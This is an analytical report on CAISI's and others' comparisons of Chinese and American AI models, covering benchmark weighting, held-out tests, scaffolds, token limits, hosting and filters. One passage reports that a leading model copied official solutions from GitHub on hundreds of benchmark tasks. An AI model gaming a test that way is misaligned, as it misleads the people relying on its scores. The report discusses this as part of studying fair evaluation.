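The table gives CAISI's scores in percent. The weights are calculated as if these nine benchmarks were the only ones, but CAISI's fit included seven others, so the actual weights may differ somewhat.

| Benchmark | Domain | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 20% | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
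| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| PortBench (held-out) | Software | 10% | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 10% | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| FrontierScience | Natural science | 10% | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural science | 10% | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
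| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |

On the last six benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 87.8, compared with 87.2 for Opus 4.6 and 91.8 for GPT-5.5. If CAISI had used only these, it would have agreed with DeepSeek that V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6. On the first three, V4 Pro averages 40.7, compared with 56.3 for Opus 4.6 and 76.0 for GPT-5.5. The eight-month lag comes mainly from those three.

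Scores on the six tests are close to the maximum, which leaves less room for a gap, but this explains only part of the contrast. On the logistic scale, Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 0.63 units on the three difficult tests. With the same advantage on the other six, Opus 4.6 would have averaged about 93% instead of 87.2%. CAISI's formula assumes that one model's advantage over another is the same in every domain, which fits V4 Pro poorly. Its 800 points combine mathematics scores near those of the best American models with much weaker results elsewhere.

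The compromise depends on the weights. The three tests on which V4 Pro did worst are a third of the benchmarks but carry half the total weight. With CAISI's weights, GPT-5.5's average is 20.0 points above V4 Pro's. If all nine benchmarks counted equally, the lead would be 14.4 points, which by a crude calculation would shorten the lag to six or seven months. Weighting domains equally is still defensible, because otherwise three contests that test much the same mathematics would count three times. But there is no technical reason for cybersecurity to count exactly as much as natural science.

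V4 Pro's cybersecurity score is also partly an estimate. The benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, draws on 285 hard exercises in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and used the IRT model to estimate its results on the rest. This can work because other models' results show how hard those tasks are, but it assumes that V4 Pro's strengths and weaknesses on them follow the usual pattern.

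Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, also trace the large gap to these three benchmarks. They add that CAISI used a simple scaffold with a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work in richer software such as Claude Code. CAISI says it used the same scaffold and budgets throughout to keep the results comparable. That is a good reason, but identical software can still suit one model better than another. Brand and Lambert disagree about what better testing would show. Brand thinks open models are close to the closed frontier, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

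### Did held-out tests expose a weakness?

CAISI attributes the difference between its results and DeepSeek's to the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek selected the ones in its own report, while CAISI's suite includes non-public tests and others that DeepSeek left out. CAISI doesn't accuse DeepSeek of training on test questions. Still, a reader could easily conclude that V4 Pro did well on public benchmarks because of contamination or because it was optimized for them, and that the non-public tests showed its true level.

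The software domain allows the closest comparison because it has one public benchmark and one held-out benchmark. The table also includes results for Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | Developer's country | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | United States | 79 | 60 | 19 |
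| Opus 4.8 | United States | 87 | 61 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74 | 44 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | United States | 73 | 41 | 32 |

V4 Pro does much worse on the held-out PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, but so does GPT-5.4 mini, an American model. The drop is therefore not limited to Chinese models. The order of two leading American models also changes between the tests, with Opus 4.8 beating GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and losing to it by 17 on PortBench. Familiarity with SWE-bench could have raised the scores of models from both countries, as OpenAI's own audit suggests. PortBench may also require a kind of long, careful work at which GPT-5.5 is unusually good.

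The cybersecurity result is harder to attribute to held-out questions. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a public benchmark, according to CAISI, yet V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on it, more than on either held-out test. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini both scored 32% on it, and their scores were within 7 points of each other on every other test both took. V4 Pro's results in CAISI's evaluation look much like those of a smaller American model, which could be strong on familiar exam formats and weak on difficult agent tasks for reasons unrelated to leaks.

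Evidence from more benchmarks does suggest that public tests make open models look better than they are. In the study of open and closed models described earlier, open models lagged behind closed ones by almost twice as long on held-out benchmarks as on public ones. The eight-month lag CAISI found is at the low end of that study's range for held-out benchmarks, even though most of CAISI's nine benchmarks are public.

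The agreement supports CAISI less than it appears to. The study also used ARC-AGI-2 as a held-out test, so the two estimates aren't fully independent. Both CAISI and the study used different tasks for their public and held-out tests. A cleaner experiment would split one pool of tasks at random, publish half, and compare the models on both halves after their developers had time to train on the published half.

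### Chinese models on ARC Prize's tests

ARC Prize's puzzles are useful for comparing models from different countries because they need very little language or local knowledge, so testing a Chinese model in English is unlikely to explain V4 Pro's score of 46% on ARC-AGI-2. People can also solve the puzzles without training. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public, out of the two to ten who attempted it. ARC Prize reports leading models' scores only on unpublished tasks, to reduce the risk of contamination and overfitting.

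A large gap in points on ARC-AGI-2 can represent a fairly short time. IntuitionLabs lists 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 52.9% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. V4 Pro's score lies between them, which implies a lag of only four to five months. The comparison is rough because CAISI averaged the scores across tasks, which differs from the official method. Even so, V4 Pro scored far above GPT-5.1, the successor to GPT-5. CAISI considered V4 Pro level with GPT-5 only on average across domains.

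The scores below are percentages from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists tests through November 20, 2026. ARC-AGI-1 is the oldest of the three benchmarks, and ARC-AGI-3 is the newest.

| Model | Country | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 | United States | July 9 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Grok 4.5 | United States | July 16 | 87.2 | 52.6 | 0.32 |
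| Kimi K3 | China | July 16 | 94.5 | 60.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | China | August 13 | 90.5 | 61.3 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | China | August 26 | 91.0 | 65.8 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | United States | September 21 | 90.2 | 61.4 | 10.05 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | China | October 17 | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| GPT-6.2 | United States | November 17 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

These results support CAISI's finding that Chinese models were well behind the best American ones on ARC-AGI-2. In the summer, Kimi K3 and the new V4 Pro were still about 30 points below GPT-5.6. But Kimi K3 beat Grok 4.5, from the American developer xAI, by almost 8 points, and DeepSeek's October model beat Grok 4.7 by almost 17. The widest gap is between the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and nearly every other developer's.

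GPT-6.2 leads DeepSeek's October model by 4 points on ARC-AGI-1, 18 on ARC-AGI-2 and 94 on ARC-AGI-3. All three benchmarks use unpublished tasks, so keeping questions private can't explain why the lead varies. Scores near the maximum hide some of the gap on ARC-AGI-1, while ARC-AGI-3 involves long tasks in unfamiliar interactive environments.

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how quickly scores on a held-out test can rise. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. Within months, the best American models were close to 100%. The first model in ARC Prize's table to pass the 5.81% that DeepSeek reached in October was GPT-5.6, in July. By the backward-looking measure, DeepSeek was therefore only about three months behind, even though it trailed the best American models by more than 90 points. That measure doesn't show how long DeepSeek will take to reach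 100%. The table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for V4 Pro or Kimi K3, so it may also understate what the best Chinese models could do.

### Can outsiders trust a private test?

Nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench for unclear instructions, faulty hidden tests or tasks that favor one developer's tools. Such problems are a real risk, since OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in many of the tasks they reviewed in the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its IRT method. In its July report, it explained how it scores PortBench and added some detail on the statistics, but as of December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI updates shows no separate publication on the benchmark or the method.

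Publishing all the tasks would destroy the benchmark's main advantage. CAISI could instead publish a sample, or let an independent auditor examine the tasks and rerun some of the models. The overall result doesn't depend on PortBench alone. If SWE-bench Verified were the only software test, GPT-5.5's weighted lead over V4 Pro would fall from 20.0 points to 17.3, and Opus 4.6 would still be ahead.

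Held-out tests are also more secret from some developers than from others. CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled, but according to its July report, it reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the tasks had to leave CAISI's own systems. ARC Prize calls its questions "semi-private" because a limited number of outside parties may have seen them. If any developer learned from this exposure, it would more likely be an American one. There is no sign that this happened with PortBench, but outsiders can't verify the claim that it is "uncontaminated".

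### Who chose the domains?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own. CAISI's main defense is that it committed to the benchmark suite before seeing the results. It also published results that favor DeepSeek. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience, and CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

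Fixing the suite in advance stops an agency from choosing tests after it sees a new Chinese model's results, but the agency can still choose areas in which American models are already known to be strong. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it used eight benchmarks in four domains. They included none of the three tests on which V4 Pro fell furthest behind. There were good reasons to replace some of the old benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, for example, all seven models scored between 85.5% and 90.2%, which made it hard to tell them apart.

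CAISI was also selective about which results it charted. One half of its chart shows benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, on which V4 Pro looks about equal to its American rivals. The other half shows only the CAISI benchmarks where V4 Pro lagged. The eight-month estimate isn't affected, because it uses the overall score, which includes the other tests. But a reader who looked only at the chart would miss V4 Pro's good results in mathematics.

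The nine benchmarks leave out much of what DeepSeek's customers use its models for. The suite for Kimi K2 Thinking included MMMLU, the translated version of MMLU, but the one for V4 Pro had no multilingual test. DeepSeek describes Chinese writing as one of the main uses of its models. In DeepSeek's own comparison on everyday writing tasks, V4 Pro won 62.7% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost 34.1%. DeepSeek chose the tasks and ran the test, however, so the comparison could favor its own model.

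V4 Pro may not have been the best model to represent China either. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 52 points on its index, ten more than DeepSeek's previous model but two fewer than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was also the best open-weight model on Epoch's index in May. An eight-month lag for V4 Pro could therefore overstate China's lag. The Decoder adds that Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady gap between the two countries, whereas CAISI's chart showed it widening.

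### The cost comparison

CAISI also compared V4 Pro's running costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

GPT-5.4 mini is a reasonable match on ability, since it scored 749 on CAISI's scale and V4 Pro scored 800. But the filter on token prices can exclude a model that costs more per token but less per task because it uses fewer tokens. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money a customer spends on failed attempts. It excluded PortBench because CAISI's method couldn't handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. The result is good evidence that V4 Pro was often cheaper than one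 similar American model, but not that it was cheaper than all of them. These limitations don't affect the estimate of the lag, which doesn't take cost into account.

### The August version

CAISI tested the April preview, and DeepSeek released an improved V4 Pro in August. Surge AI gave the new version 59.7 on its index of professional work, 10.6 points above the preview. Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 66.8. On ARC-AGI-2, the August version scored 61.3%, compared with the preview's 46% in CAISI's test, although the two results came from organizations that score the benchmark differently. The best American models had also improved by then, so the higher scores alone don't show that DeepSeek had reduced its lag.

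## How test conditions affected the scores of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The company said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. In July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before Z.ai's model. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for some of the tests and its own scaffold for others, and it tested versions of the American models that the public can't use. Each of these choices could have biased the comparison.

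### Where GLM-5.2 fell behind

The table gives CAISI's scores in percent. The standard errors in the last column treat the two models' results as independent.

| Benchmark | Domain | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8's lead | Standard error of lead |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PortBench (held-out) | Software | 41.7 | 60.7 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 11.8 | 2.5 |
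| ExploitBench | Cybersecurity | 21.4 | 38.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 39.3 | 48.4 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| FrontierScience | Natural science | 74.5 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural science | 91.4 | 90.9 | −0.5 | 2.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | −1.5 | 1.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95.5 | 97.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | −2.1 | 1.6 |

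The two models scored about the same on GPQA Diamond and in mathematics. Opus 4.8 was clearly ahead on PortBench, in which an agent rewrites a program in another programming language, and on ExploitBench, in which a model builds attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

Z.ai's claim was about coding and CAISI's placement was about overall ability, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists nine coding results, and GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 on eight of them. It has no results for Opus 4.7, so readers can't use it to check the lower end of the claim. On NL2Repo, which tests whether an agent can generate a whole code repository, the card reports scores of 48.9 for GLM-5.2 and 69.7 for Opus 4.8. This gap is larger than the one on PortBench, so CAISI's test conditions are unlikely to have created the PortBench gap on their own.

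The six-month lag is harder to interpret. CAISI had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which is four months older than GPT-5.2. Yet V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored within about 2 points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that both took, and GLM-5.2 led by 7 points on the other, CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI also dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its calculation and added ExploitBench between the two reports, so the difference between the two lags doesn't show that Chinese models caught up by two months.

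### The prompt

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* divides the choices that affect a score into how testers set up the benchmark and how they access the model. Many of these choices matter little alone, but together they can produce a score that differs substantially from the developer's. Even for GPQA Diamond, a simple multiple-choice test, four popular evaluation programs use four different prompts. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so a range this wide could be due to chance.

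The prompt mattered more for GLM-5.2 in mathematics. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3% on the three contests, against 96.7% for Opus 4.8. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have averaged roughly 87 to 92%, clearly behind Opus 4.8.

The prompt contains no mathematical help, so GLM-5.2 must already have been able to solve these problems. The grading program may have had trouble finding answers in another layout, or Z.ai may have trained the model with this layout. In either case, the higher score better measures the model's mathematical ability.

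CAISI doesn't say whether the other models received the same prompt. Its mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro match those it published in May, which suggests that it did not retest them. Any difference in prompt can't have lowered Opus 4.8's average much, because a perfect score would have raised it by only 3.3 points.

### The scaffold

For most of its agent tests, CAISI ran every model in the same simple scaffold, ReAct, in which the model reasons about the task, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. Z.ai chose a different scaffold for each benchmark, including OpenHands with a tailored prompt for SWE-bench Pro and Anthropic's Claude Code for ProgramBench.

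In Z.ai's model card, the choice of scaffold changes whether GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.8 scores higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Opus 4.8 led by 85 to 81.0 when both models ran in a scaffold called Terminus-2. GLM-5.2 led by 82.7 to 78.9 in a second row, labeled "Best Reported Harness" (harness is another word for scaffold). But the 78.9 listed as Opus 4.8's best result is about 6 points below its Terminus-2 score. If each model gets the higher of its two scores, Opus 4.8 leads by 85 to 82.7.

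Estimates of how much scaffolds affect scores vary widely. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that, on the benchmark's public leaderboard, the same model's scores in different scaffolds had a median range of 15.6 points, compared with 12.0 points for different models in the same scaffold. Some of this variation comes from how much work each team put in, and even repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

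Other experiments found smaller effects on accuracy. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, measured differences of 0 to 8 points for the same model, although the number of tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, also found that scaffolds affected the cost of open-weight models more than their accuracy. However, the leading models in their main comparison all scored between 87% and 99%, which leaves little room for a scaffold to affect accuracy.

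A scaffold makes a comparison unfair when it suits one model better than another, but a large effect on scores doesn't necessarily do so. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites an evaluation in which switching scaffolds lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Claude led by 22 points either way. Given the ranges Epoch AI found, the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking could vary by as little as 4 points if the same scaffolds suited both models, or by as much as 26 if the best scaffold for one was the worst for the other.

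How often this happens depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where the choice of scaffold can largely determine which model looks best. Nobody has published such a figure for PortBench. ReAct could explain the whole gap there only if it lowered GLM-5.2's score by 19 points more than it lowered Opus 4.8's, which is possible but would be extreme.

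### Token budgets and low SWE-bench scores

An agent can keep working until it finishes or runs out of tokens. CAISI limits what it calls weighted tokens:

W = O + 0.23U + 0.02T

Here O is the number of tokens the model writes, U is the number of different input tokens it reads, and T is its total input, counting repeats. T grows quickly because the model receives the whole conversation again at every step. For example, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 different ones, with a total input of 5 million, uses 100,000 + 46,000 + 100,000 = 246,000 weighted tokens. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond.

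CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and attributes this to its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a more generous setup, with limits of 2 million new tokens and 20 million repeated ones. The run in the example could grow to about twice its size before reaching CAISI's limit, and about four times before reaching Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also gives its models two specialized tools for editing files and tells them after every step how many tokens remain. Its scores rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, so the rise can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

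The token limit can greatly affect a model's score. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading models with different limits. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software-engineering tasks by about 25%. Around 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. Extra tokens didn't help on the medical test HealthBench, probably because a model can't check its answers there the way it can check code by running it.

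These results don't show that CAISI's limits were too low. AISI counts total tokens, and an agent with the token mix in the example could use about 20 million of them before reaching 1 million weighted tokens. It is also unclear which model a higher limit would favor. AISI found that newer, stronger models gained more from extra tokens, which would widen Opus 4.8's lead. But if GLM-5.2 needs more tokens for the same work, it would have reached the limit more often and would gain more from raising it. CAISI could settle this by publishing how often each model reached the limit.

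### Compression and the choice of host

Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which saves memory but can make its answers worse. Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 in 16-bit and 8-bit versions, according to its code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. The model has 744 billion parameters, so the 8-bit version needs about 744 gigabytes for the parameters alone and the 16-bit version about twice that.

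CAISI downloaded the compressed 8-bit version and ran it on its own cloud servers, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to users. It then repeated two of Z.ai's tests, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, to check that neither the compression nor a faulty setup had lowered the scores. CAISI got 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with Z.ai's 91.2%. The compressed version was the right choice for a comparison meant to reflect what users get.

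CAISI ran the model itself, so it also avoided a dilemma that most outside testers face with open-weight models. They can send their questions to the developer's own service, which should run the model correctly. But Epoch AI notes that these services often protect data less well than other hosts, so a private benchmark might leak. Or they can use a third-party host, which may run the model badly and lower its score.

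Epoch AI considers the choice of host the largest source of variation in scores, especially for open models. It ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished answers, or cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised. One host ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Hosts also did noticeably worse with the recent GLM-4.6 than with established models such as Qwen3, which makes it hard to test new releases quickly. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, so the differences are larger than they would be in its published scores.

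Even the software interface can have a large effect on scores. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that using its own interface instead of the standard one raised its model's score by 23 points on tau-bench, which tests how an agent deals with a simulated user. OpenAI reports that its newer interface raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%.

Moonshot has investigated the same problem for its Kimi models. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd scores users had obtained for K2 Thinking came from wrong settings, and that differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts were widespread. Moonshot has an interest in blaming hosts for low scores, but its account agrees with Epoch AI's tests. It now publishes tools for checking hosts. One is a mathematics test with long answers, which can reveal damage from compression that shorter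 tests miss. Another tests whether the model calls tools correctly, because tool-calling errors accumulate in agents.

CAISI's check of its setup on AIME 2026 is similar to Moonshot's mathematics test. But as with V4 Pro, CAISI didn't check its setup on an agent test, and GLM-5.2's largest deficits were on agent tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, so a serious fault in its tool calls is unlikely.

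### Safeguards

Commercial models often run behind additional filters that block dangerous requests or answers. CAISI tested the capabilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without these filters, which the public versions have. Its copy of GLM-5.2 had no such filters to begin with. All models kept their trained tendency to refuse requests.

Testing the American models without their filters was a fair way to measure ability. If a filter had stopped Opus 4.8 from building an attack, its ExploitBench score would have reflected Anthropic's restrictions rather than the model's ability. But a security company choosing between the public versions may get less from Opus 4.8 than its 16.7-point lead suggests. In a separate test of ten ExploitBench tasks with the public safeguards on, GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI didn't publish full ExploitBench scores for the American models with their filters on, so the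 size of the effect is unknown. The filters should matter much less for mathematics or for rewriting ordinary programs, so they don't explain the gap on PortBench.

### Which conditions should be the same

*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends scoring every model's answers the same way. How strictly to standardize prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that works badly for a model shows little about what it can do.

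To compare ability, testers should therefore use the same tasks, scoring rules, number of attempts and spending limit for every model, and turn off additional filters for all of them. They should also give every model the same internet access. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks once they blocked the site. Because any single spending limit can favor one model, results at several limits are better than one score.

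Testers should run each model with the prompt, randomness settings, reasoning effort and interface that work best for it, on a host that runs the model as its developer intended. They should put the same effort into finding those settings for every model. If they look up Z.ai's preferred prompt, they should look up Anthropic's too. They should also do any tuning on separate practice questions, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends. Otherwise, they may fit the prompt to the test.

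Scaffolds are the hardest case. A shared scaffold may suit some models better than others, but giving each model its own makes it unclear how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do. For a dispute like the one over GLM-5.2, testers should do both. If Opus 4.8 led by about 19 points on PortBench in ReAct and also when each model ran in its developer's preferred scaffold, the choice of scaffold would no longer plausibly explain the gap.

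## Conflicting rankings of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, a month after Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Soon afterwards, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that the commanding American lead in advanced AI was gone. Moonshot had claimed less in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), where it acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a noticeable gap in user experience.

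### Where K3 matched American models

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests. K3 beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30 of them. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The table breaks these wins down by Moonshot's categories.

| Category | Tests | Wins over Opus 4.8 | Wins over GPT-5.6 Sol | Wins over Fable 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent tasks | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
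| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| All tests | 35 | 30 | 19 | 12 |

Vision and agent tasks make up 24 of the 35 tests. K3 beat Sol on 54% of all the tests, but if the four categories counted equally, its win rate would be 46%. So even K3's majority of wins depends on how many tests of each kind Moonshot included. The reasoning category has only three tests, and two of them are the same exam, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with and without tools.

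Counting wins also ignores their size. K3 beat Sol by 9.9 points on one coding test and by 0.1 on a test about office documents, and each counts as one win. Five of K3's 19 wins over Sol were by less than a point.

Test conditions seem to matter less here than the choice of subjects. Moonshot ran K3 in its own scaffold on most of the coding tests and took many rivals' scores from public leaderboards. But on DeepSWE, K3 scored almost the same in Moonshot's scaffold (67.5) as in a standard one (67.3). Moonshot also built at least three of the 35 tests, but K3 beat Sol on 18 of the other 32.

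The analyst scaling01 points out that the list has no tests of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or long documents, and no serious mathematics. In scaling01's view, the results show that K3 is comparable to the leading American models at coding, but not that it is better overall than Opus 4.8 or Sol.

Outside rankings also put K3 near the top. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks. That put K3 third, behind Fable 5 at 60 and Sol at 59, and well ahead of GLM-5.2 at 51. K3 came first in Arena's web coding ranking, in which users compare web pages that models have built. It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking.

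### Where K3 was well behind

Epoch AI's first results for K3 were less favorable. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. OpenAI has had access to most of the FrontierMath problems, so its model is not an ideal comparison. Still, none of Moonshot's 35 tests would have revealed a weakness in advanced mathematics.

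The largest gap was in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after K3's release, reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. On a second test, with a maximum of 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5.

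The 76% figure applies only to the American models that are best at this kind of work. In its separate report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave Opus 4.8 a score of 38.1% on ExploitBench, 6 points above K3's. The two reports may not be exactly comparable, because GLM-5.2's score differed between them by about 3 points, but Opus 4.8 seems to have been much closer to K3 than to the American leaders. The size of K3's deficit therefore depends heavily on which American model it is compared with.

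The assessment was also preliminary. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone, but used more tasks in more areas for the other models, so K3's estimate has a wider margin of error. As in CAISI's GLM-5.2 tests, they turned off the American models' additional safeguards.

The result fits an earlier estimate for open-weight models in general. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, UK AISI had estimated their lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Neither figure is much evidence of K3's ability at mathematics or ordinary programming.

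Later Kimi models will be harder to judge on cybersecurity tests. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the ability of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks, so a low score could partly reflect that decision. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro nevertheless scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's index of cyber tests, up from K3's 41%.

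### How one model got two different lags

In July, scaling01 estimated K3's backward-looking lag as 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of the ECI. Each range is based on the release dates of the two American models that K3 scored between. On the Artificial Analysis index, these were Opus 4.8, released 49 days before K3, and Fable 5, released 37 days before it. On the ECI, they were GPT-5.3 Codex, released in early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early March.

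Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of it in July. An extra point on a benchmark adds the same amount to the index whether that point was easy or hard to gain.

The ECI has no fixed weights, and a benchmark has little influence on a model's result if the model scores close to the maximum on it. For example, K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond. Under the logistic formula, a score near 50% changes about four times as much as a score of 93.5% for the same small change in capability, if the two benchmarks are otherwise equally sensitive.

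The two indexes also include different tests. For the preliminary ECI, scaling01 used:

- two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and FrontierMath
- three tests of science and general knowledge, GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA Verified and HLE
- chess puzzles
- two agent benchmarks, PostTrainBench and APEX-Agents

That selection covers mathematics and knowledge, where K3 was relatively weak, much more heavily. With the ECI, analysts don't have to choose weights, but someone still has to decide which benchmarks to run.

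Before Epoch AI's first results came in, scaling01 predicted K3's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score, using the relationship between the two indexes for other models. The prediction was 158.3, and the score calculated from actual results was 155.5. The leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so the 2.8-point difference equals about 2.4 months of progress. K3 may therefore have done better on Artificial Analysis's tests than other models of similar general ability do. The evidence is weak because the actual score was within the prediction's 80% interval of 154.5 to 162.0.

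The preliminary ECI had its own 90% interval, from 153.9 to 158.2. At 158.2, K3 would still have been below GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag would have stayed between 4.4 and 5.3 months. At 153.9, K3 would have been slightly below GPT-5.2 Pro, according to the scores Epoch AI published in September, and the lag would have been at least seven months.

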